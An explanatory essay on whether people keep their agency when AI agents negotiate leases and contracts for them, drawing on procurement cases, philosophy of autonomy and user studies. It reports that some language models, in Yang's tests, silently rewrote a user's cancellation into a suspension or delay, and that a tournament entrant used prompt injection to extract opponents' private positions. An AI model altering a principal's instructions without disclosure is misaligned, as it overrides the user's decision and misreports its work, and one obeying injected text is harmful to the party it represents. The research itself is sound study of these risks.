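# Keeping human agency when AI systems negotiate and decide for people

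## How AI systems came to bargain and decide for people

Automated negotiation is the use of software to make, weigh or accept offers for someone else. Computer scientists have worked on it since the early 1980s, and by 2021 a few large companies were using it to negotiate with their suppliers. Since 2025 consumers have been able to have an AI system make a purchase for them. These systems are built on a language model, a program trained on text to read and write ordinary language. Similar systems now help with choices that involve no bargaining, including medical ones.

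An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as making an offer or a payment, rather than only answering questions. The person it acts for is called the principal. Human agency is a person's capacity to set goals, make choices and act on them as their own, though philosophers disagree about what "as their own" requires when somebody else does the choosing. The worry is that a person can get a good deal from a negotiation without being the one who decided on it.

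### Proposing, exploring, concluding

An AI system can do three things for its principal, the person it acts for. It can propose a deal, such as $1,400 a month for a one-year lease. A bad proposal does little harm, because the person can ignore it. The system can also explore, which means searching through possible deals or sellers and working out what each would be worth. Delegating exploration gives up more control than it seems to, because whoever does the searching also decides which options the person never sees. Finally, the system can conclude a deal, which commits the person and is hard to undo.

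*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of dividing this work. An advisor recommends a move, which the person accepts, edits or ignores. A coach comments on a move the person has drafted, before it goes out. A delegate makes the move itself. The advisor therefore explores and proposes, while the coach only explores, looking for problems in the person's proposal. The delegate can do everything, including the conclusion. Products from 2025 include all three. An ordinary chatbot answer is advice, Google's Guided Learning and OpenAI's Study Mode are coaches that prompt the user to reason first, and ChatGPT Agent and Gemini's Agent Mode are delegates. The roles can overlap in practice, since a delegate that must ask before it pays is close to an advisor, and an advisor is effectively a delegate if the person accepts every suggestion without thinking.

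The idea of such a scale goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a technical report on the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. The report gave engineers a way to describe the steps between full human control and full machine autonomy. Unlike operating an undersea arm, negotiation involves another party with its own interests, and the principal's result depends on what that party will agree to.

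### The vocabulary of a deal

Suppose a tenant and a landlord must agree on the monthly rent and whether the lease runs for one year or two. The tenant would want slightly lower rent for the longer lease because it makes moving harder. The landlord would accept much lower rent for it because keeping a tenant saves the cost of finding another.

| Lease | Least the landlord would accept | Most the tenant would pay | Surplus |
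|---|---|---|---|
| One year | $1,400 a month | $1,500 a month | $100 a month |
| Two years | $1,250 a month | $1,450 a month | $200 a month |

The two middle columns show the reservation values, the worst terms each party would still accept. These depend on what else is available to each party. For example, a tenant with a second flat lined up would not pay as much for this one. The zone of possible agreement lies between the two values and contains the terms that both parties prefer to no deal. The surplus is the value a deal creates for the parties beyond what they would have without it. Here the surplus depends on the length of the lease, and the rent only divides it between the parties.

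If they sign for one year at $1,450, each gains $50 a month. Signing for two years at $1,350 would give each $100 a month. A deal is Pareto-efficient when no change would make one party better off without making another worse off. In this example, every two-year lease inside the zone is Pareto-efficient, and no one-year lease is.

Efficiency doesn't determine how the gains are divided. A two-year lease at $1,440 is also efficient, but it leaves the landlord $190 better off and the tenant $10 better off. The tenant would have done better with the inefficient one-year lease at $1,450. So even if AI agents raise the total surplus in a market, a given principal may not have gained anything.

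The order in which the two sides settle issues also matters. If they fix the rent at $1,450 before discussing the length of the lease, the tenant has nothing to gain from a second year, and they miss the better deal. *Computers That Negotiate on Our Behalf* (Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) explains that package deals are more efficient than settling issues one at a time, because the parties can trade one issue against another. However, the number of possible packages multiplies with each added issue.

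### Software that bargains with suppliers

Baarslag and colleagues sort the research up to 2017 into three strands. Trading programs, such as the "sniping" tools that place eBay bids in the last second, could run without a human but followed simple rules written in advance. The negotiating agents that researchers enter in an annual competition formed their own beliefs about an opponent and acted on them, but took the principal's preferences as given. Negotiation support systems such as Inspire, which people used in real life, assisted and trained human negotiators but left the decisions to them. Fully autonomous negotiators were "still a thing of the future", and software could not yet arrange even the personalized renewal of an energy or mobile phone contract.

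Large companies came to use AI negotiators by starting with an easier problem, the "long tail" of supplier contracts that are each too small to justify a human negotiator's time. *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions* (Kahn, 2021) describes how the startup Pactum handled these contracts. Before any bargaining, the company and Pactum's negotiation experts worked through what the company wanted on price, delivery, payment dates and guarantees, which of these it would trade for which, and which terms it would refuse. A chatbot then asked the supplier questions to learn its preferences, and looked for the terms that were worth most to the company while leaving the supplier reasonably content.

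Pactum's founder told Kahn that a large customer such as Walmart gained 2.8% to 6.8% in profitability on each deal. Pactum later said that Walmart saved 3% on average and that its system negotiated with 2,000 suppliers at once. These are the vendor's own figures for its product. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* repeats the later claims and cites a 2023 Bloomberg report in which about three quarters of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a human. One of Pactum's price plans in 2021 charged $600 to $6,500 per successful negotiation, which gave the company an incentive to close deals.

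The software's authority varies with the contract. Revilla and Saenz (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, distinguish three stages. In the assisted stage, the AI drafts and flags but sends nothing to outsiders. In the semi-autonomous stage, it can accept pre-approved clauses or move prices within set limits. In the fully autonomous stage, it handles the whole negotiation. At Maersk, the shipping company, a human expert approved the final agreement. At Walmart, the software settled replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval. By July 2026, Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone were all running AI negotiators at scale and on binding terms, according to *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), by the payments trade outlet PYMNTS. The outlet also reported that the rules for governing these negotiators were still catching up.

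It is easy to overstate how widely AI negotiation is used. Baarslag (2024), in *Multi-deal Negotiation*, reports that 95% of European businesses still negotiate without help from computers, but that figure is doubtful. The body of the paper uses 95% only for a 2020 estimate by Microsoft and Ernst & Young of the share of European procurement companies that had potentially valuable uses for AI. Baarslag's technical point, that the algorithms available in 2024 could not coordinate complex negotiations over several interdependent deals, is better supported. A magazine publisher faces this problem when it needs two litres of yellow ink in total and is bargaining with sellers in three countries, because each deal affects how much ink it needs from the others. Two thousand separate talks don't require that coordination.

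### Language models and the consumer

Language models opened such software to more people, because a principal could write what they wanted instead of filling in a formal table of issues and weights. But *The Automated but Risky Game* (June 2025) still found few systematic studies of how a consumer's agent fares against a business's agent, or of how the outcome changes when one agent is more capable than the other.

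A team led by Jared Curhan and Michelle Vaccaro at MIT has since run more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents designed by entrants from over 40 countries. PYMNTS reports that warm agents consistently beat ruthless ones, whose counterparts tended to walk away. Another successful entry used prompt injection, planting text that the opposing model treats as an instruction, to get opponents to reveal their private negotiating positions. In the rental example, this could make the tenant's agent disclose the $1,450 figure, a tactic that would not usually work on a human broker.

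By October 2026 an agent could put groceries in a cart and pay for them if the retailer allowed it, as PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) describes. Personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots are part of the same trend, and in Anthropic's Project Deal agents closed deals without first asking their principals. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) argues that AI systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, often too fast for a human to oversee in real time, so limits have to be set beforehand. Principals therefore have to make many of their decisions before any offer exists.

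### What the 2017 roadmap thought was missing

Baarslag and colleagues named three things the software of 2017 lacked to represent a person in negotiations: knowledge of the domain and of the person's preferences, a long-term perspective, and the user's trust. They wanted progress on all three together, but it has been uneven.

Domain knowledge has improved the most. In 2017 an expert had to build a formal model of whatever was under negotiation, and a wrong model meant wrong bids. Now a language model can read the lease. Learning people's preferences has progressed less. People tire of questions, so the roadmap proposed that an agent ask during the negotiation, and only when the answer was useful enough to justify interrupting. Suppose our tenant expects a job offer in another city and would pay no more than $1,300 for a two-year lease. The surplus on two years drops to $50, the one-year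 lease becomes the efficient one, and the compromise of two years at $1,350 leaves the tenant $50 a month worse off than no lease at all. The agent could have found this out with one question. Pactum's corporate customers answer such questions at length, with experts to help them, and can spread the effort over thousands of similar contracts, while a tenant with one lease to sign may type two sentences. A longer questionnaire wouldn't solve the problem either, because people have trouble stating what they want, and their rankings can flip when the same outcome looks like a loss instead of a gain.

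The long-term gap has partly closed. Revilla and Saenz report that Maersk's system got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier, so software can learn about a counterpart. Keeping up with a person over time is harder. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) observes that language models can pick up signs of preference in conversation, but that earlier methods often had no formal way to update their estimates during talks. The paper is about the other side's preferences, but a principal who changes their mind presents much the same problem, because an agent relying on old answers will pursue outdated goals. Baarslag and colleagues also mention, as an opportunity, that an agent could steer its user's experience to promote preferences that are easier to satisfy, though this sounds more like a threat to human agency.

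According to the roadmap, whether people trust an agent enough to give up control depends on how well they understand its reasoning and the consequences of its actions. Its model was a telephone operator who may approve deals within a set range and refers doubtful cases to a superior. Companies have built roughly this kind of system, with price limits and human approval, and Revilla and Saenz report that adoption at Dell and Walmart grew once the tools showed how they reached a decision. Consumer products gained the power to conclude deals while the preference problem was still unsolved. People may well use such an agent without understanding it, so adoption is weak evidence that the problem has been solved.

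### Overload and opacity

People can lose control of a decision through overload, when they have more options, issues or requests to weigh than they can handle well. Ten lease terms with three possible settings each make 59,049 different leases, too many for anyone to compare. A tenant may focus on the rent and neglect the other terms, accept whatever the AI lists first, or stop reading and leave the whole decision to the AI. In each case, nothing is hidden from the tenant, who keeps the formal power to refuse but lacks the time or attention to use it.

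Opacity is a person's inability to see which options an AI considered or why it chose as it did. Even a very small decision can be opaque. If an agent shows its principal one flat and gives a sensible reason for choosing it, the principal can accept or reject the flat with almost no effort. But they cannot judge the search, because they cannot tell whether the agent looked at three flats or three hundred, or whether the stated reason was the real one. Showing people more information is the obvious remedy, but it can easily overload them.

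## What it takes for a delegated deal to remain your own

Overload and opacity would be minor problems if all a tenant needed was a good lease. People disagree about whether the tenant needs more, and they give five main answers to what keeps a deal the tenant's own. The first is that the deal serves the tenant's preferences, the second that the tenant could have stopped it, and the third that the tenant would endorse it on reflection. The fourth is that the deal responds to the tenant's reasons and can be traced back to someone who understood the system. The fifth is that the tenant's own judgment went into it.

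### One lease, signed four ways

In the earlier example of a two-year lease, any rent from $1,250 to $1,450 a month suits both sides. If an AI agent handles the talks, the tenant could end up with the lease in several ways.

- A good deal, never reviewed: the tenant asks the agent to look for a flat. It finds one, signs at $1,350 and sends a confirmation.
- A poor deal, knowingly approved: the agent brings an offer of $1,440 and explains that another round of talks would probably get the rent down to $1,350. The tenant understands this, wants the search to be over and signs.
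- A good deal, approved unread: the agent negotiates $1,350 and asks for approval. The tenant taps "approve" without opening the lease.
- A deal closed within limits: on Monday the tenant tells the agent that until Friday it may sign for two years at up to $1,400, in either of two neighbourhoods, if the building allows cats. On Wednesday it signs at $1,350 without asking again.

Three of these leases have identical terms. If some of the three are more the tenant's own than others, the difference must come from something other than the terms.

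### Good results and revocable authority

The simplest answer is that only the result matters. This fits how economists treat delegation, as a principal–agent problem. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes this as handing a task to an agent with different motives, which may withhold information or put its own interests first. If different motives were the only problem, the tenant would have no complaint about an agent that wanted exactly what they want. The lease that the tenant never saw would be as much their own as the one closed within limits, and the $1,440 lease would be the worst of the four.

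This standard depends on what counts as a preference. The tenant who signed at $1,440 wanted the search to end. If that wish counts, the poor deal served the tenant's preferences, and every deal that someone knowingly accepts serves theirs. A deal can fail this standard only if something other than the choice itself determines the person's preferences, such as the reservation values the tenant had beforehand.

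Those values may not exist. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that a person's reasons often fail to rank their options. One example, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is a choice between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist. Neither has to be better, yet it would be odd to call them exactly equal. A tenant might face the same difficulty in choosing between the freedom of a one-year lease and the lower rent of a two-year one. If the two leases were exactly equal, $5 off either would settle the choice, but for many people it wouldn't.

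When an agent chooses for such a tenant, what it takes over depends on why the tenant's reasons don't settle the choice. Some philosophers attribute this to vagueness. On their view, "better for me" has several reasonable meanings, each of which produces an answer, so an agent that picks one does little harm. Ruth Chang thinks instead that the options are "on a par", and that people settle such choices by committing themselves to one option, which gives them a reason they didn't have before. In a passage that Kozlovski quotes, Chang calls this "the point at which we come into our own as self-governing agents". If Chang is right, an agent that settles on two years hasn't discovered the tenant's preference, because the tenant didn't have one yet. The argument has little force for the rent itself, since nearly every tenant would rather pay less.

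*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper from the company Wyrde AI, bases delegation on authority instead. The paper classes an agent as delegated if it has a mandate, a record of what the agent may do for a principal, and otherwise as autonomous, regardless of who owns it or where its goals came from. The principal creates the mandate by authorizing the agent and can revoke it. The mandate covers the goals, scope, duration, tolerable risk and any constraints. A self-driving car is therefore delegated if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip.

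Ferreira also gives a measure of what a principal loses by delegating:

*agency loss = value of the best authorized action − value of the action taken*

The mandate supplies the values on both sides of the formula. If rent was the mandate's only criterion, and the agent with the $1,400 limit signed at $1,350 when it could have got $1,300, the loss is $50 a month. The formula doesn't apply to the tenant who had only asked the agent to look, because signing was outside the agent's authority. Ferreira scores that separately as a violation, which a good rent can't offset, whereas under the preference account a good rent would have excused the signing.

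Ferreira's definition identifies whose authority an AI acts under but doesn't explain how a person keeps their agency. Requiring that the tenant can stop the agent, change its instructions or withdraw its authority would be a natural extension, but not a sufficient one, because a tenant who revokes the mandate on Thursday is still bound by a lease the agent signed on Wednesday. Tomašev and colleagues accordingly want stricter safeguards for tasks that nobody can undo, such as sending an email to an outsider, than for drafting one. The power to stop a deal is also of little use to someone who doesn't know when to use it, like the tenant who approved the lease unread and had no idea whether to refuse it.

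### Endorsement on reflection

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt looked for self-government inside the person. Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* explains his 1971 theory. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a person's will is the desire that moves them to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire, and a second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves them. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug and takes it, but wants to be moved by the desire to abstain. The addict's will isn't free because it isn't the will the addict wants to have.

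The theory distinguishes between two tenants who sign the same poor lease. One gives in to impatience and wishes they were not someone who does that. The other decides that a free weekend is worth the extra $2,160 over two years, and stands by that decision. The $1,440 lease is the second tenant's own in a way that it isn't the first's. Frankfurt also described a "wanton", who has no second-order volitions and doesn't care which desire wins. A person comes close to this if they approve whatever an agent sends and have no view on whether to be someone who does that.

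Frankfurt argues that people must bring their will into line with their second-order volitions themselves, and that a match by chance isn't enough. His theory concerns a person's own will, so applying it to software is a stretch, but it explains the unease about the lease that nobody reviewed. The tenant may be delighted with the flat, but from their point of view it was luck that the agent signed something they liked.

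A familiar objection is that the theory leads to a regress. If a desire is mine because a higher desire endorses it, something has to make the higher desire mine too. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes two lines of reply. "Structural" theories, including Frankfurt's, look at how a person's desires fit together. "Procedural" theories, including Gerald Dworkin's, look at how the person came to hold them. In *The theory and practice of autonomy* (2008), Dworkin also applied the concept of autonomy to cases where people choose for others, including paternalism and proxy consent in medicine.

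An AI agent makes the procedural question hard to avoid because it influences the wishes it then serves. If it shows a tenant only two-year leases, the tenant may reflect, find that a two-year lease suits them and endorse it without reservation. Their desires are fully consistent, but the way they formed is a problem because the agent showed them no alternatives.

Endorsement may also mean little when a person can't judge what they are endorsing. *Autonomy and Orthonomy* argues that governing oneself always depends on a capacity to govern well. A tenant who can't tell a fair rent from an outrageous one might sincerely approve of everything the agent does. Asking what a person *would* endorse is also risky, because it lets a vendor claim approval that no one gave.

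### Tracking reasons and tracing responsibility

A theory from the debate over autonomous weapons does not require a person to make each decision. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) builds on an account of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. A phobia fails the first condition because it can keep someone indoors even when they see a strong reason to go out. Brainwashing fails the second because the person's behaviour responds to somebody else's reasons. The paper turns these into two conditions for technology, called tracking and tracing.

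Tracking means that a system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and would have been different if those reasons had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take this idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which someone who knows a thing wouldn't believe it if it were false. They illustrate it with software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. Its answers were right, but it relied on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

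An agent can likewise choose the right lease for the wrong reason. Suppose it signs a two-year lease for a tenant who wants to stay put. If it always picks the longest lease to get the lowest rent, it would have done the same had the tenant been expecting a job offer in another city, and the lease suits this tenant only by coincidence. No one can tell from one good lease whether the agent responded to the tenant's reasons. Someone would have to change those reasons and see whether the agent's choice changed with them.

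Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to know what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them to account. They don't have to be directly involved. People who settle an important matter by tossing a coin, for example, can't blame the coin, because they knew what they were relying on.

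The condition can fail even when everybody means well. In one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples, the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so nobody both understands it and feels answerable for its use. The same could plausibly happen with a consumer product, with a software vendor in the programmers' position and a tenant in the commanders'.

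To determine whose deal a lease is, the theory has to be narrowed to the principal's reasons, because it currently counts those of any relevant human, including a designer or legislator. If an agent steered tenants towards landlords who paid its vendor, it would track the vendor's reasons, and an executive there might understand and accept responsibility for every detail. That could be meaningful human control, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say is compatible with bad goals, but the tenant wouldn't have it. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* refers to the reasons of a system's "designated controller(s)", which for a delegated deal would have to mean the principal.

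Kozlovski argues that a system can't follow the balance of a person's reasons when those reasons don't favour either option. He considers several proposals for which reasons a system should track and finds that none handles this case adequately. For the lease, a partial remedy is for the agent to hand the choice between a one-year and a two-year term back to the tenant and keep bargaining over the rent.

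A human signature also doesn't guarantee that anyone can give the reasons for a decision. Kozlovski discusses Herbert, an imaginary executive who rejects a job applicant on the advice of an accredited but secretly biased system. Herbert can explain why he trusted the system but not why it advised against her, so he does little more than pass on its decision. The tenant who approved the lease without reading it is in much the same position if a flatmate asks about the no-subletting clause, though the tenant, unlike Herbert, could have looked for the reasons.

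### Judgment that fades with disuse

On the remaining account, agency means using one's own judgment, and a person who stops using it gradually loses it. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, worry that people whose AI assistants act as their proxies might never develop certain skills, or might lose them, and might then doubt whether they are in a position to question the assistant. That doubt connects this account to the others, because revocation and reflective endorsement both rely on a person who can tell when something is wrong.

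The argument for this is stronger than the evidence. Chai and Railton cite a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which AI advice eroded people's confidence in their own beliefs, and people deferred to it even where they had evidence against it. This supports the worry about deference, but a single experiment on advice can't show whether years of delegated bargaining would make people worse at bargaining.

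Chai and Railton also offer a way to keep the AI's agency apart from the person's. They list seven capacities that agents have to different degrees:

1. representing the world and the available actions
2. having goals
3. forming expectations about what each action is worth
4. deciding
5. planning and monitoring oneself
6. learning when results differ from expectations
7. doing all this without outside control

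A robotic vacuum cleaner has some of the traits of agency. An AI agent that negotiates a lease has many more, although its human operators still supply most of its goals.

The list describes what makes something an agent, regardless of whom it acts for, so it can be applied separately to the tenant and the software. The software compares offers, plans its bids and learns from the landlord's replies in the same way whether or not the tenant has set limits. A tenant who sets a $1,400 limit has chosen a goal, formed an expectation about the market and made a decision, while one who types "find me a flat" has supplied little more than a goal. Their agents may be equally capable, so a more capable AI doesn't automatically leave the person it acts for with less agency.

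Learning is the easiest of the seven to lose without noticing. It depends on a difference between what someone expected and what happened. A tenant who never guessed what the rent would be can't be surprised by it, so they learn nothing about rents during the lease.

### Where the accounts disagree

| What makes the deal the tenant's own | Good deal, never reviewed | Poor deal, knowingly approved | Good deal, approved unread | Deal closed within limits |
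|---|---|---|---|---|
| It serves their preferences | Yes | Poorly | Yes | Yes |
| They could stop or change it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the agent signed |
| They would endorse the goals and the process | Only if they are glad to have it sign unasked | Yes, unless they disown the impatience | Doubtful for a two-year lease | Yes, if they stand by the limits |
| It tracks their reasons and traces to their understanding | No, they had asked it only to look | Yes | Tracking perhaps, tracing no | Yes, if they knew what the agent could do |
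| They used their own judgment | No | Yes | No | Yes, in setting the limits |

The preference account is the only one on which the deal nobody reviewed ranks above the one the tenant knowingly accepted. A defender could count this in the account's favor, because the lower rent leaves the tenant more money for things they care about. That may be a good reason to prefer the deal, but it doesn't show that the tenant made it.

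The lease approved unread is the more troublesome case for product designers because it passes the two tests that are easiest to check from outside: the price is good and the person pressed the button. Researchers on automated weapons have met the same problem. According to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, requiring an operator in the chain of decisions is not enough, because operators have little time and incomplete information and tend to accept what the machine proposes.

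Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, argues that having the final choice over whether to use AI-written text doesn't by itself establish control over what that text does. Yang tested this with 360 people in a simulated investment. They first worked with a scripted assistant on a letter recommending a startup to other investors. Later in the story, they decided to withdraw their own money and asked the assistant for a letter cancelling the investment. For one group of 60, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment and didn't tell them about the change. They could read the full letter and send it, ask for changes or hold it back.

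Of the 60 people who received the altered letter, 45 sent it and so asked for a suspension, seven sent a cancellation and eight sent nothing. In the group whose assistant did as they asked, 53 of 60 sent the cancellation. People who received the altered letter were no more likely than the other group to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision. Afterwards, 11 of the 45 who had sent the suspension letter said they still wanted to cancel.

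The other 34 said that they now wanted to suspend, but this result is harder to interpret. Yang asked only after the letter had gone, so some of them may have noticed the change and agreed with it. Even with the obedient assistant, 43% preferred suspension afterward, which suggests that many people weren't firmly attached to a decision they had been assigned in a story. No real investment was at stake either. But the altered letter was plausible. In a separate test, Yang had six language models help a founder think through taking a company public. The founder then decided to keep it private and asked for an email to the board. In 36 of 90 runs, the models wrote an email that announced a pause or a delay instead, and only nine emails carried out the decision cleanly.

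Yang proposes that an assistant disclose any important departure from its instructions outside the document and get explicit approval for it. But interruptions can make people less likely to follow through. When the scripted assistant first asked whether people wanted to hear its opinion, about 61% sent a letter, compared with 88% when it simply complied. Every letter they sent followed the instruction.

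The deal closed within limits does best in the table, but only while the tenant's wishes stay the same. If the tenant finds a flat they love at $1,450 on Wednesday and tells the agent to take it, the agent should follow that latest instruction under the revocation account. Under the endorsement account, the limit set on Monday may be the tenant's considered view, and may have been meant to guard against this kind of enthusiasm. One programmer in Yang's collection of user reports told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because the programmer wanted to learn. The assistant later refused a request for complete code, and the programmer was pleased. Ferreira has a workable compromise, in which an instruction alone can't widen a mandate, but the principal can amend it by the same kind of formal act that created it, so the tenant can take the flat after pausing to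 raise the limit.

### What people keep when they hire a lawyer or a broker

People have long let others bargain for them, and few would say that a woman who sells her house through a broker has lost her agency. She may never meet the buyer or know how the broker arrived at the asking price, and she probably signs some pages unread. If that is acceptable, the worry that people lose their agency when AI negotiates for them could be little more than prejudice against machines.

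The comparison does show that people don't have to do the bargaining themselves for a deal to be theirs. A good lawyer can even increase a client's agency by achieving things the client could not. But the house seller who uses a broker keeps more control than it seems. If the buyer appoints her broker, she no longer has a representative. If the broker decides that she ought to move to the country and sells on that basis, the goal is no longer hers. If she can't dismiss the broker, the arrangement begins to look like guardianship. And if the broker turns down an offer and won't say why, she can't tell whether she still has any of the other kinds of control.

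She therefore still chooses her representative, sets the goals, can revoke the representative's authority and can get reasons when she asks for them. She doesn't have to use these powers constantly. She can ignore the broker for a month because she could call tomorrow and get an answer. The law also imposes duties on representatives, such as loyalty, so that clients don't have to watch everything.

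Withdrawing an AI agent's permissions may take a few seconds, while dismissing a lawyer can be expensive and awkward. The agent will also answer questions at any hour. But its speed gives the principal less time to change her mind. If a broker needs a week to arrange a sale, the seller has a week to call it off. Software that can find a flat and sign for it within a minute leaves almost no time to revoke its authority before it signs.

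A tenant has less control over who represents them with an AI agent than with a human broker. The tenant can choose among products, but the vendor can replace the model inside one without the tenant noticing, whereas a client would notice if a different broker turned up. Ferreira separates the authority that a customer gives an agent from the vendor's power to run it or shut it down. A tenant may therefore set the agent's authority without controlling who or what exercises it.

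The tenant can state goals in ordinary language, but something then has to turn the words into behaviour. Ferreira's example is "take care of my travel", which has to become standing tasks, a spending cap and a judgment about how much punctuality matters. Mistakes can enter at each step. Brokers also translate instructions this way, but they do it in conversation and can object. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of human organisations for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. They argue that a current AI system complies with any request that doesn't conflict with its safety training or system instructions. They would like agents to challenge a request, or ask a human to confirm it, when its context makes it ambiguous.

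Reasons on request are the hardest condition to compare between AI agents and human brokers. An agent can always produce an explanation, but it may not be the real one, and some philosophers hold that hidden reasoning undermines autonomy in itself. Ferreira notes that a principal sees only a record of the agent's behaviour, not its internal state. The same is true of a broker. Chai and Railton observe that human minds are opaque too, that people manage to live together regardless, and that researchers can probe a neural network in ways they can't probe another person. But a broker has to answer for the explanation. With an AI agent, the vendor or another person must take on that role, as the tracing condition requires.

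The comparison with brokers is least reassuring when people delegate many of their deals. Most people sell a house only a few times in their lives and make their other bargains themselves, so they get plenty of practice at judging deals. An AI agent could take over the phone contract, the insurance and the groceries too. Managers can supervise only a limited number of subordinates well, a limit known as their span of control, and Tomašev and colleagues say it is crucial to establish how many AI agents a person can oversee without too much fatigue or error. A tenant with a dozen agents could have the right to question and dismiss each of them but not have time to do so.

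## A rental negotiation with too many issues to track

A single lease with enough open terms can overload a tenant, just as a dozen agents can. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *From Overload to Convergence*, tested how many terms people can handle when they bargain as tenants with an AI landlord. The study didn't test AI that negotiates on a person's behalf, but it still matters for delegation, because a tenant who loses track of seven terms while bargaining would probably also struggle to check a seven-term lease that an agent had negotiated.

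The 32 participants had an average age of 25 and came from local universities and institutions. All had negotiated a rental before. Each completed eight negotiations, covering one, three, five and seven issues first without a visual aid and then with it. An issue was a term to settle, such as the deposit or the pet policy. Every issue had seven options, so seven issues allowed 823,543 possible leases. The two sides had 15 rounds or 15 minutes to agree. Participants received about $10, plus a bonus of up to $30 depending on how well they bargained.

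OpenAI's GPT-4 played the landlord, with instructions to maximize its own score and avoid compromises that didn't raise it. Each side had a private table showing how many points every option was worth to it, and the tenant's table stayed on the screen throughout. Participants therefore knew exactly what they wanted, which real tenants often don't. They had to keep track of the offers and work out which options were worth most to the landlord.

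### Why meeting in the middle loses value

One of the issues was which utilities the rent would include.

| Utilities included | Tenant's points | Landlord's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. None | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| 2. Internet only | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| 3. Internet and water | 30 | 80 | 110 |
| 4. All except electricity | 55 | 65 | 120 |
| 5. All utilities | 80 | 50 | 130 |
| 6. All utilities and cleaning | 100 | 35 | 135 |
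| 7. All inclusive | 110 | 20 | 130 |

A tenant who can't see the landlord's points might propose option 4 as a fair compromise. But option 4 creates 120 points in total, 15 fewer than the 135 from option 6.

If utilities are the only issue, though, the landlord has no reason to agree to option 6. Moving from option 4 to option 6 gives the tenant 45 points, but the landlord loses 30. With utilities alone, every option in the table is Pareto-efficient, because each step down the list helps the tenant and hurts the landlord. The net gain of 15 points can benefit both sides only if the tenant concedes something on another issue.

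The rent offers a way to do that. A rent of $2,000, the middle option, was worth 55 points to each side, while $2,200 was worth 20 to the tenant and 95 to the landlord. If they take the middle option on both issues, the tenant gets 110 points and the landlord 120. If the tenant pays $2,200 and gets all utilities and cleaning, the tenant gets 120 points and the landlord 130, so both are ten points better off. To find this deal, the tenant has to consider the two issues together and accept a bad rent for the sake of the utilities. With seven issues there are 21 such pairs, not counting trades that involve three or more.

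### The drop after three issues

Without the aid, tenants did about as well with three issues as with one, but worse with five and worse still with seven. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai scored each tenant as a percentage of the most they could have earned in that negotiation. The table gives the size of each fall in scores as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by a measure of how much the scores vary. By convention, 0.8 counts as a large difference. A minus sign means that scores rose.

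| Change in the number of issues | Fall without the aid | Fall with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| One to three | −0.67 (not significant) | −0.19 (not significant) |
| Three to five | 1.12 | 0.18 (not significant) |
| Five to seven | 0.97 | 0.23 (not significant) |

As issues were added, unaided tenants also took longer to start typing a reply and went back to their own earlier offers more often. They reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration, and less confidence that they had got the best possible result.

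The drop in performance seems real. Participants negotiated the four issue counts in different orders, and the order didn't significantly affect their payoffs, so practice and tiredness don't explain the drop well. The exact threshold is less certain. Nobody negotiated exactly four issues, so performance could have started to fall anywhere between three and five.

The points system may also have made the threshold unrealistic. Every issue counted equally, so neglecting the noise policy could lose a tenant about as many points as neglecting the rent. A real tenant can neglect terms that hardly matter to them, and might cope with seven issues if only two were important. But unequal priorities are one more thing to track, and the landlord's priorities are hidden. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai chose equal weights partly because an AI could exploit the more complex trades that unequal weights create,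 which an actual landlord's AI would be free to do.

A tenant who gets 60% of what is available on seven issues may be better off than one who gets 75% on three, so a falling percentage doesn't mean that tenants should negotiate fewer terms.

Parmar and Silpasuwanchai cite research on negotiations between humans as evidence for the same threshold. *Expanding the pie or spoiling the cake?* (Warsitzka, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) pooled studies covering 38,063 negotiations. Up to three issues, the number of issues had no significant effect on the two sides' joint gains. Beyond three, each additional issue was associated with worse results. Adding issues didn't make people more likely to walk away without a deal, so an overloaded negotiator may have no warning that anything has gone wrong.

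The agreement on a threshold of three issues is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, the threshold changed with the data. An earlier version of the analysis, in the dissertation *On Solving Puzzles with Numerous Pieces* (Warsitzka, 2020), used 22,914 negotiations and found the threshold at five issues. Beyond that, each added issue was associated with a loss of 2.33 percentage points of the greatest possible joint profit, a fairly gradual decline. Second, only six experiments at the time had directly varied the number of issues in live negotiations. The rest of the evidence came from comparing studies with different bargaining tasks, and a five-issue task may differ from a three-issue one in many other ways.

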